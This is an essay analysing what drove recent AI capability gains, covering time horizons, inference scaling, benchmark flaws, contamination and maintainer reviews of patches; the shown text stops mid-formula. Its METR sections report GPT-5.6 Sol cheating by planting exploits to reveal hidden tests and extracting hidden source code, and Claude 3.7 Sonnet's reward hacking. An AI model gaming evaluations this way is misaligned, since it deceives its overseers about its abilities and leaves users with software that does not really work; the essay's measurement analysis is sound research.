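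### Three minutes without writing anything down

A model that has to answer immediately can't use a long chain of thought, run tests or try again. Its performance therefore measures how much it can work out inside the network, and better pretraining should improve that.

*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures this on 43 benchmarks from different fields. The researchers estimated how long people need for each question and calculated a 50% time horizon for models that answer without writing a chain of thought (CoT). Leading models such as GPT-5.5 reached about three minutes, and the horizon has doubled roughly once a year since 2019. The researchers were mainly interested in safety, because developers can't check unwritten reasoning for dangerous plans.

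Over two years, doubling once a year gives a fourfold increase, while METR's latest trend for agents, tenfold a year, gives a hundredfold increase. Most of the growth in METR's time horizon must therefore come from what models do over many steps, which reasoning training, agentic training, inference compute and scaffolds all affect.

That doesn't quite show that they caused the acceleration. METR's time horizon was doubling every seven months before 2024, so it was already growing faster than the horizon for answers given without written reasoning. If the horizon for those immediate answers kept growing at a steady rate through 2024 while agents sped up, that would count against pretraining as the cause. A single average rate since 2019 is compatible with steady growth, but it could also hide a moderate change of pace.

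A slow improvement in immediate answers can also improve agents a lot. Halving an agent's chance of a fatal error at each step doubles the length of task it can complete. Better pretraining could lower that error rate without raising scores much on a test of three-minute questions. Epoch AI sees exponential growth in what models can do without written reasoning, and doesn't think reinforcement learning is driving it. The two kinds of progress may therefore have mostly separate causes, with pretraining improving each step and later training making more steps useful.

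### How much comes from longer thinking?

Toby Ord thinks that most of the benefit of reasoning models comes from the extra text they write. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which lets users choose how long it thinks, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord assumed, as Epoch AI had, that both use the same base model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores form a nearly straight line when plotted against the length of its output on a logarithmic scale. The older model's distance below that line is the gain from training when both models write equally long answers, and the rest of the improvement comes from writing more.

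| Test | Gain at equal length, in points | Gain from longer output, in points | Share from longer output |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Epoch AI had used the same data to divide the gain about equally between training and longer thinking. It counted all of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain with thinking mode off as a benefit of training. But even in that mode, the model wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, and Ord's method corrects for this. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a better base model, the true gain from reinforcement learning would be smaller still.

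These percentages depend on the order in which one adds the two ingredients, however. Let $S_0(c)$ be the original model's score with inference compute $c$, and $S_1(c)$ the trained model's. Ord divides the improvement between a short answer of length $c_0$ and a long one of length $c_1$ like this:

$$S_1(c_1)-S_0(c_0) = \underbrace{[S_1(c_0)-S_0(c_0)]}_{\text{training}} + \underbrace{[S_1(c_1)-S_1(c_0)]}_{\text{longer output}}.$$

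One can just as well lengthen the output first and add the training afterwards:

$$S_1(c_1)-S_0(c_0) = \underbrace{[S_0(c_1)-S_0(c_0)]}_{\text{longer output}} + \underbrace{[S_1(c_1)-S_0(c_1)]}_{\text{training}}.$$

If the original model rambles when it writes 30 times as much, longer output adds nothing in the second version, and the whole gain is attributed to training. The same data could then give a share for longer output of either 82% or zero on MATH level 5. Ord accepts that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use the longer chains productively. The calculation shows that users have to pay for most of the gain every time they run the model, but not that they could have had it without the training.

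All three tests also consist of maths or science questions. For agents, Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* divides the cost of having a model attempt one of METR's tasks by the number of hours a person would need to do it. On a chart METR published with its evaluation of GPT-5, a human software engineer costs about $120 an hour. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 costs $350 an hour at the limit of what it can do.

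Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, so part of METR's trend may reflect a willingness to spend more. Ord calls this moderate evidence. The chart includes few models, the correlation is weak, and METR's price estimates for OpenAI's models may be several times too high.

### Bigger tasks or less efficient work?

In *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research objects that a higher bill doesn't necessarily mean more inference scaling, because a longer task takes more work for a person too. The useful measure is the agent's cost as a share of what a person would cost for the same task.

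Suppose last year's agent could do a one-hour task for $12, when a person would charge $120. This year's agent does an eight-hour task for $96, when a person would charge $960. It still costs a tenth as much as the person, so the agent has become more capable at the same relative cost. If the agent instead costs $480 for the eight-hour task, its relative cost has risen from 10% to 50%, and some of the progress came from spending more. Developers can't repeat that increase many times before the agent costs more than the person.

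Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was sustainable, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The graphs in Greenblatt's essay illustrate the argument with invented data, so they aren't evidence for it. Ord's essay on agents already divides the cost by human hours, and its few real data points tend to support the opposite view. Comparing how fast the cost per task and the time horizon have doubled could settle the disagreement. If cost doubles faster, Ord is right that part of the trend is unsustainable.

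Falling costs for the same result are a better reason to doubt that inference compute explains most of the progress. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. Epoch AI found that in December GPT-5.2 reached about the same score with 5 million tokens, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given level of capability falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Part of this comes from cheaper chips and from smaller models that imitate larger ones, and benchmarks may overstate how capable those small models are. But reaching the same score with less than an eighth of the tokens means that the models themselves had improved. More inference compute can raise the best score available at a given time without explaining why the next year's model does better on the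 same budget.

### The jump with Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On the company's own version of the capabilities index, it represented about six months of progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations, including a fluke, an unusually large training run, general agent skills that improve at an increasing rate, and AI-assisted research. He finds the first two most plausible.

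Mythos cost about five times as much to use as Opus, which suggests that it was about five times as large. Price is only a rough guide to size, because a company can charge more for a model that has no equal. Pretraining compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so if the estimate is right, Mythos needed about five times the compute for the same amount of text, and about 25 times if the text grew in proportion. If compute normally grows fourfold a year, even a fivefold increase amounts to 14 months of growth at once.

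The small improvement in Claude Opus 4.7 supports this explanation. Anthropic released the model nine days after announcing Mythos, and Epoch AI scores it one point above Opus 4.6. A much better method of reinforcement learning would probably have helped this smaller model too, unless it finished training too early to use the method. Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research but kept the details secret, so a new method remains possible.

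The size of the jump also depends on the index. Outside estimates that convert Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos at about 161, roughly on the trend since 2024, and Todd reports that even this may be slightly too high. His best guess is that Anthropic's version includes more programming and agent tasks, so Mythos may have been exceptional mainly in those areas. More training on software tasks could explain that, but so could a larger base model, which can gain more from the same training.

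### The missing experiment

The most direct public comparisons would be between a general model and a version with extra training for coding. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 Code scores 150.5 on Epoch AI's index, and the more general Kimi K2.6 scores 151.0. METR measured a time horizon of 2 hours and 42 minutes for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. That is only slightly longer than GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes.

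These small differences don't show that software training adds little. Moonshot and OpenAI haven't confirmed that the models in each pair share a base, and the general models have almost certainly had a lot of software training already. Epoch AI also warns that specialised models can score low on its general index despite being very good in their own field.

A proper experiment would compare four copies of one base model from a leading company. One would get no reinforcement learning, one only reasoning problems, one only multi-step software tasks, and one both. Let $S_{rs}$ be a copy's score, where $r$ is 1 if it had reasoning training and $s$ is 1 if it had software training, and each is 0 otherwise. Software training adds $S_{01}-S_{00}$ to the base model's score and $S_{11}-S_{10}$ to the reasoning model's. If the second difference is larger, each kind of training makes the other more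 effective, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit between them.

The developer would also need a copy that gets extra reasoning training in place of the software tasks, and one that gets extra pretraining, each with the same amount of additional compute. Otherwise the software copy might do better only because it had more training. All the copies should use the same scaffold and have the same limit on inference costs. Testing each copy at several limits, and once without written reasoning, would also settle much of the argument between Ord and Greenblatt.

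One such experiment would measure only the gain for a single model, so the developer would have to repeat it on each generation to explain a faster pace. Suppose that software training adds five points to the 2024 model's score, eight to the 2025 model's and 11 to the 2026 model's. The gain grows by three points a year, which is the amount software training adds to the yearly pace. The pace on Epoch AI's index rose from about six points a year for models without reasoning to 14 for reasoning models, so software training would explain three of the eight additional points.

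Outsiders can't run this experiment on the models that set the trend because they don't have the base models, the training environments or enough chips. They can compare released models, but Ord notes that such comparisons include the effects of every other improvement made between releases, not just reinforcement learning. Ord thinks that people inside the leading companies could easily separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking with data they already have. Separating the effect of software training from that of other reinforcement learning would take new training runs, because the companies normally mix many kinds of task. Outsiders can run a smaller version of the experiment on an open base model, as several of the teams in earlier sections did in part, but the result might not hold for a much stronger model.

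Even a leading company would now have trouble finding a starting model that hasn't benefited from this training. The code on the web increasingly includes work by agents, so a copy of the model with no software training of its own would still benefit from other models' training, much as DeepSeek-V3 did. To remove that benefit, the company would have to filter the agents' work out of its data and repeat the pretraining.

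## Did skills that can be checked automatically improve faster than others?

If reinforcement learning on checkable tasks caused the speed-up, progress should have accelerated more in work that a program can grade, such as programming and mathematics, than in work that needs a person's judgement. If bigger pretraining runs caused it, the gains should have been broader, because a larger base model gets better at predicting nearly every kind of text.

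It isn't enough to show that models are better at code than at philosophy, or even that they are improving faster at code, since both may have been true before 2024. The test compares how much each pace changed. If $g_c$ is yearly progress on checkable work and $g_j$ is yearly progress on work that needs judgement, the quantity of interest is

$$\Delta = (g_c^{\text{after}} - g_c^{\text{before}}) - (g_j^{\text{after}} - g_j^{\text{before}}).$$

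Suppose the yearly gain in checkable skills rose from 6 points to 14, and the yearly gain in judgement rose from 4 to 6. Then $\Delta$, the difference between those two increases, is 6 points, which would be hard to explain by broad scaling.

A positive $\Delta$ could have causes other than reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that AI companies explicitly targeted programming and maths, which they could have done with better pretraining data or paid demonstrations as well as with rewards. A $\Delta$ of zero wouldn't rule out an effect of reinforcement learning, because what a model learns on checkable tasks may carry over to everything else.

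Capability also lacks a true scale, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, so ten points on a maths test and ten points on an essay test may not be comparable. A clear break in one trend but not the other would be better evidence than a difference in points.

### Time horizons outside software

Human working time is the closest thing to a common unit. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated how long people need for the tasks in nine existing benchmarks and used published scores to estimate time horizons.

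| Kind of task | 50% time horizon, early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, maths contests, science questions | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or website | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla's system) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | – |

Computer use was far behind, but it was not obviously improving more slowly. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or a lag of nearly two years at four months per doubling, which is also METR's estimate. Many of the failures were simple mistakes. In a sample of failed attempts on OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, more than 75% involved inaccurate mouse clicks.

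The doubling times are rough because, where only a total score was available, METR assumed that doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, the average on its own software tasks. Suppose all the tasks in a benchmark take people an hour, and the best score rises from 50% to 80%. The odds of success have quadrupled, so under METR's assumption the time horizon has grown fivefold. If the odds of failure instead rise by a factor of 3.3 with each doubling of length, the horizon has only a little more than doubled. On LiveCodeBench, METR found that estimating from total scores gave faster growth than using the detailed data.

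The method doesn't work at all for some tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extrapolating from these scores gives a horizon of more than 1,000 minutes, but a longer video doesn't necessarily require more steps of work.

A larger problem is that almost everything this study measures can be checked automatically, so it hardly tests whether checkable skills improved faster. METR points out that developers can easily raise benchmark scores with reinforcement learning, because running and grading the tasks usually costs little. Driving is the exception to this checkability, but Tesla's system isn't a general language model, so its slow progress is little evidence of how such models respond to training. The study also gives most domains a single doubling time, with no separate figures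 for before and after 2024.

A task can be easy to check and still be poorly suited to reinforcement learning. According to METR (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. Anyone can see whether there is coffee in the cup, but a developer can't make ten thousand copies of a kitchen and reset them after each attempt. Reinforcement learning needs inexpensive, repeatable attempts as well as a clear result, and software offers all of these.

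### Tasks that need judgement

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks without an automatic check. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

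These results show that models are weak at such work, but not that they are improving slowly. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. This progress is consistent with the lack of useful designs if a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. But verbal grades don't give a growth rate, least of all for the years before 2024.

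Counting useful designs can also hide fast improvement. If a design must be at least three standard deviations better than the current model's average to be useful, about one in 740 will qualify. If the next model's average is one standard deviation higher, one in 44 will qualify, but a batch of 20 designs will contain no useful ones about 63% of the time.

Other comparisons also show only a gap in performance at one time. METR has found that agents do substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when a program scores it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. To measure a difference in pace, researchers would have to run models from 2023 and 2024 on the same tasks and have people grade the results without knowing which model produced them. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR update, expects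 trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

Most of the measures that show acceleration cover checkable work. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks had nearly doubled in pace since October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index behind this estimate measures tasks that are easy to verify and could exaggerate the real improvement.

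The second half of $\Delta$, the change in how fast AI improved at work that needs judgement, is therefore close to unknown. The evidence is consistent with a speed-up concentrated in checkable skills, but it would look much the same if progress on judgement had also sped up and nobody had measured it.

### Mathematics sped up as well

Mathematics is a more informative case than computer use or driving because it can be checked automatically but isn't software. Epoch AI's mathematics index accelerated along with its general index. In METR's comparison, the time horizon on practice problems for the AIME competition doubled about every three months, near the fast end of the range.

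Training on code repositories probably did not directly cause the acceleration in mathematics. A maths contest problem has no files to search and no tests to run, and DeepSeek-R1 made large gains in maths with very little reinforcement learning on software engineering. In both mathematics and software engineering, developers can generate many attempts and automatically reward the correct ones. The acceleration is therefore better evidence for the effect of rewards on checkable tasks in general than for the effect of rewards on software tasks in particular.

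The gains also extended to other subjects with definite answers. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025), in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, give these approximate figures for the best models:

| Test | Around the start of 2025 | October 2025 | Growth in the odds of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, expert questions from over 100 fields | 5% | 25% | 6.3 times |
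| FrontierMath | 10% | 25% | 3 times |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 75% | 85% | 1.9 times |

The last column is only a rough guide, since the same gain in ability can raise scores more on some tests than on others. Still, progress on the broadest exam didn't lag behind progress on the maths test. Bengio and colleagues write that these improvements came largely without larger training runs, which is evidence against pretraining compute as the main cause. But even the exam's history and law questions have definite answers, so it covers many subjects without showing whether judgement improved.

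In the November 2026 essay *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason to expect AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years. The comparison is strongest for the parts of research where, as in mathematics, results can be checked quickly. A test can show within minutes whether a program runs faster, but a choice of research direction may take months to produce results, and the project can fail for reasons unrelated to that choice.

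How easily a research task can be checked only partly predicts whether agents can already do it. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Tests and timers can grade much of that code, so other kinds of difficulty matter too.

### Does training on software help with anything else?

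If software training improved other skills, it could have contributed to the speed-up in mathematics. The clearest early experiment is SWE-RL, from February 2025, which trained a model to repair bugs in a single pass and rewarded it for resembling the human patch. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct for 1,600 steps, each with 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, or about 820,000 attempts in total. They excluded every repository that appears in SWE-bench.

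The resulting model solved 41.0% of SWE-bench Verified, but with a lot of help at run time. A fixed pipeline had the model choose the relevant files, write 500 patches per issue and write tests that reproduce the bug. It then used up to 30 of those tests to pick one patch. With only 20 patches per issue, the score was 33.6%. The model had trained only on writing patches, so its ability to find files and write tests is a modest example of transfer.

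Wei and colleagues also gave several versions of the model the files that needed fixing and had each produce one repair. As a control, they fine-tuned a copy of the same Llama model on worked solutions to issues from the same set of pull requests, mixed with general coding and conversation data.

| Version | Correctly formatted | Issues repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Original, majority vote among 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% |
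| Fine-tuned control | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward only for an exact match | 94.2% | 29.0% |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Much of the improvement is in formatting. The version trained with the exact-match reward almost never matched the human patch, and its average reward was still about zero at the end of training. It can't have learned much about good repairs from that reward, but it did learn to avoid the −1 penalty for badly formatted replies. This alone was probably enough to raise its score from 5.4% to 29.0%, about four fifths of the full gain. Rewarding similarity to the human patch added the other 5.8 points.

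Formatting also matters in the tests outside bug repair. The next table gives the scores of the original model, the control and the model trained with the similarity reward.

| Test | Original | Fine-tuned control | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (short functions) | 76.2 | 73.2 | 79.9 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, instruction version (using libraries) | 28.4 | 25.7 | 28.4 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard, completion version | 29.1 | 24.3 | 29.1 |
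| CRUXEval, predicting a program's input | 60.5 | 68.4 | 71.6 |
| CRUXEval, predicting a program's output | 61.9 | 75.1 | 75.5 |
| MATH, strict grading | 63.2 | 54.0 | 73.7 |
| MATH, lenient grading | 70.9 | 71.7 | 73.7 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 86.5 | 85.3 | 86.8 |

Most of the 10.5-point gain on MATH comes from answer formatting, so it is weaker evidence than it appears that training on bug fixing improves mathematical ability. Strict grading accepts only answers in the requested form, and only the model trained with reinforcement learning used that form consistently. Lenient grading, which also accepts another common way of marking the answer, reduces the gain to 2.8 points and turns the control's apparent loss of nine points into a gain of almost one.

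The other results are mixed. Wei and colleagues describe improvement in five areas outside bug repair, but the scores for using libraries didn't change. The gain on HumanEval+ is six of 164 problems. The gains on CRUXEval are large, but the control showed most of the same improvement, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. On MMLU, the one test of general knowledge, the model gained 0.3 points.

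The experiment does show that the model could specialise without getting worse elsewhere, whereas the control got worse at writing short functions and using libraries. Wei and colleagues think the model improved because it had learned to spend more effort on reasoning, for instance by questioning its first assumption or trying a different approach. That would explain why it improved more at tracing programs and solving maths problems than at recalling facts. It would also mean that the effect should be smaller for current models, which, unlike Llama-3.3, have already been trained to reason at length.

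SWE-RL didn't involve agents, so it can't show whether habits learned over many steps carry over to other tasks. The 2026 experiment by Mehta and colleagues on Kimi K2.7 Code did use agentic training, and the model improved on unfamiliar command-line tasks and very long projects. This shows that the benefits of agentic training can extend beyond the scaffold and task format it used. But those tests were still computer work with a definite result. A stronger test would train an agent only on repositories, then have people compare its legal memos or research proposals with those of a copy that had the same amount of extra training on something else.

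### One general ability or several?

Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and the Epoch Capabilities Index relies on this to give each model a single score. If there were only one underlying ability, it would make little sense to ask whether checkable skills had improved faster than others.

A single ability can't be the whole explanation. In the index's formula, a model with a higher capability $C_m$ has a higher expected score on every benchmark, so two tests should never consistently rank the same two models in opposite orders. Yet the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores below GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on the index and beats both on METR's agent tasks. Adding a term for a second ability allows this:

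$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b) - \lambda_b V_m}}.$$

Here $V_m$ might be a model's skill at multi-step work, and $\lambda_b$ is how much benchmark $b$ depends on that skill. $\lambda_b$ would be near zero for a test of short science questions and large for METR's tasks. The extra term describes the pattern but doesn't identify the training that produced it.

Factor analysis is the usual way to look for such hidden abilities. It takes the correlations between many test scores and finds the smallest number of underlying quantities that could produce them. This can mislead when applied to AI models, because newer models are better at almost everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the skills they measure are unrelated. Similarly, height and vocabulary are strongly correlated among children of different ages because both increase with age.

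A made-up case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose two skills have entirely separate causes, and developers improve each by 10 points a year. Individual models differ from the trend by a standard deviation of 2 points, independently for each skill. The correlation between the skills is then

$$r = \frac{v_t}{v_t + v_e},$$

where $v_t$ is the variance that comes from release dates and $v_e$ is the variance among models of the same date. For models released evenly over three years, $v_t$ is 75 and $v_e$ is 4, so the correlation is 0.95. An analyst would find one powerful general factor even though improving one skill does nothing for the other.

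For models released within the same three months, $v_t$ falls to about 0.5 and the correlation to 0.12. Comparing models of similar age is therefore a much better test of whether models that are better at coding are also better at, for example, judging arguments. However, developers release only a few leading models in any three months, and many of those have been trained on one another's outputs.

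## Do the test gains show up in real software work?

Developers train coding agents largely on repaired bugs from open-source projects, then test them on other bugs of the same kind. Benchmark scores can therefore rise faster than usefulness. An agent may score higher by remembering a published fix, learning what hidden tests usually require, or cheating.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

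By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures, OpenAI took 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts and had at least six software engineers review each one (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026). The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

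In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require one particular implementation. For example, the tests for a task from the code checker pylint import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the bug report. In another 18.8%, the tests check behaviour that is missing from the description. A task from the maths library SymPy describes one bug, but its tests come from a change that fixed three.

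OpenAI's audit found 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 problems it didn't cover. Epoch AI had estimated that only 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. If those 82 can't be solved without inside knowledge, an agent without it could score at most about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the limit.

Unfair tests lower scores, but scores rise when a model's training data includes the test problems or their solutions, which is called contamination. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, requires a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description doesn't mention. The model's chain of thought included the detail that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. Those 31 tasks account for 6.2 points, about as much as the best score had risen in six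 months, though the model may have guessed some of the answers.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a task's identification number. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead.

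OpenAI later withdrew that recommendation too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks are broken. The best score on the benchmark's public tasks had meanwhile risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Solving every sound task would earn only about 70 points, so at least about 10 of those 80 points came from broken tasks. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests accept an incomplete fix, but OpenAI's two reviews found that only 4% and 9% of the benchmark's tasks had this flaw. The remaining points from broken tasks presumably came from guessing or remembering what an unfair test required.

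These problems have less effect on experiments with a fixed base model, such as those by Golubev and colleagues, because both versions of the model were trained on the same web pages. Reinforcement learning could still teach a model to make better use of what it has memorized, or to guess the function names that strict tests require. Comparisons between models released years apart are more affected, because the solutions have had more time to enter the later models' training data.

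### Would maintainers accept the patches?

In March 2026, METR (2026) measured how often maintainers would reject a patch that passes its tests. It recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them.

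Maintainers are also inconsistent. When METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even after this correction, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests.

That is strong evidence of a gap in level. The evidence that acceptance also grew more slowly is much weaker, because the answer changes with the models and projects included:

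| Data | Test score minus acceptance, in points | Shortfall in yearly growth of acceptance, in points (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All five models and all three projects | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
| Only models that were the best at release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| Only scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Only Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |

A negative number means that acceptance grew faster than test scores. METR itself calls the result on growth only suggestive.

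Acceptance can also gain fewer percentage points than test scores when maintainers accept a constant share of passing patches. If they always accept half, an agent whose test score doubles from 40% to 80% also doubles its acceptance rate, from 20% to 40%, but the test score gains 40 points and acceptance gains 20. In METR's sample, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed the tests on 30 of 95 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 15 months later, passed on 63, a gain of about 27 points a year. If maintainers had accepted a constant half, acceptance would have grown about 14 points a year more slowly than the test scores. The measured shortfall was 9.6 points a year, so there is no sign that the acceptable share of passing patches shrank.

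The reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't properly fix the bug. This fits Anthropic's later admission that Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to hack rewards. With Claude Opus 4, many failures became working but poorly written patches, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models of its time. Training against tests may have widened the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers for one generation, but later models narrowed it again.

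METR doesn't conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the patch. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. But METR also made it easier for the agents' patches to be accepted by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests and by removing leftover debugging files.

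### A time horizon of 11 hours, or 270

METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run in the same basic scaffold. On one task, the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

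The model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to more than 16 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needs. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

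Counting cheating as failure can underestimate what a model can do, because it might have solved the task honestly without the shortcut. But for somebody who needs working software, a program that passes its tests only by cheating is a failure. The 11-hour figure is therefore the most relevant to usefulness, as long as METR catches the cheating. METR searches for it with language models, keywords and human reviewers, but any cheating it misses raises the measured horizon. If newer models cheat more, or hide it better, missed cases would also make progress look faster than it is.

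Training on hackable tasks is an obvious possible cause of cheating, but METR notes that the wording of tasks and the scaffold's instructions also affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication, although METR writes that it changed no conclusions as a result.

### What METR's tasks leave out

METR's tasks are tidier than most work even when nobody cheats. METR describes them as self-contained, well specified and automatically scored.

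Witkin argues that these limits make the results almost meaningless, citing METR's own list of differences from real work. The agent rarely has to coordinate or compete with anyone, conserve a scarce resource, or deal with a situation that changes on its own. A single mistake rarely has serious consequences. METR scored its original tasks on 16 such kinds of "messiness", and no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

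The figure covers models available in early 2025, so it can't show how well current agents do on such tasks. METR found in its original paper that success rates had risen at a similar pace on the messier and the tidier tasks. Messiness was therefore a good reason to doubt that a one-hour time horizon applied to ordinary work, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend.

Witkin also suspects contamination. About a third of the tasks in METR's main collection, HCAST, have public solutions. Witkin could trace 35 of the 46 groups of HCAST tasks behind the original graph. Eleven of those had public solutions, and another ten had public tasks but no public solutions. Contamination could distort the measured growth in ability as well as its level if later models had seen more of the solutions.

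The human times also have problems. METR found most of its testers through its employees' professional contacts, and the times for these tasks come from only 286 successful attempts. The narrow recruitment is a better objection than Witkin's, which is that hourly pay rewards slow work, because METR also paid bonuses for speed. One bonus, for beating everyone else on a task, was the hourly rate multiplied by the average time. At $75 an hour on a four-hour task, an extra hour earned $75 and could cost the fastest tester $300.

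A small number of tasks can also strongly affect the trend. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the horizon of leading models rose from one hour to four hours during 2025, a range in which the original collection had only 14 tasks. With 14 tasks and a true success rate of 50%, chance alone produces a typical error of 13 percentage points in the measured rate. The enlarged collection has a similar weakness among its longest tasks. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task might change a 14.5-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to eight hours or 20.

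### Nine minutes at Google, 16 at OpenAI

In 2026, OpenAI and Google began to publish how often agents succeed at the work their own staff give them. From these figures, Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI. The OpenAI estimate includes an upward adjustment for unclear or impossible requests and faulty tools.

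Naam compares these lengths with METR time horizons extrapolated from scores on capability indices. The extrapolated horizons are 41 times Google's figure and 33 times OpenAI's, or roughly six to nine hours. METR's timed tasks don't support values that high at 80% success. The longest measured horizon on Naam's chart is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview.

OpenAI described its method in September. An AI classifier examined researchers' sessions with coding agents, looked for evidence of whether each task had succeeded, and estimated how long a person would have needed. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

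In November, OpenAI published a longer series with an updated method. It reports that between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks but 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. Work that looked finished could still need substantial correction.

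The two figures behind the 33-fold gap between benchmark and workplace measure different things. METR's testers are new to the project, and Naam cites estimates that a specialist could be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long its own specialists would take, this difference alone could reduce the gap from 33-fold to about threefold.

Real requests also include some that no agent could satisfy, while METR tries to remove broken tasks. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of impossible requests. METR's curve then becomes

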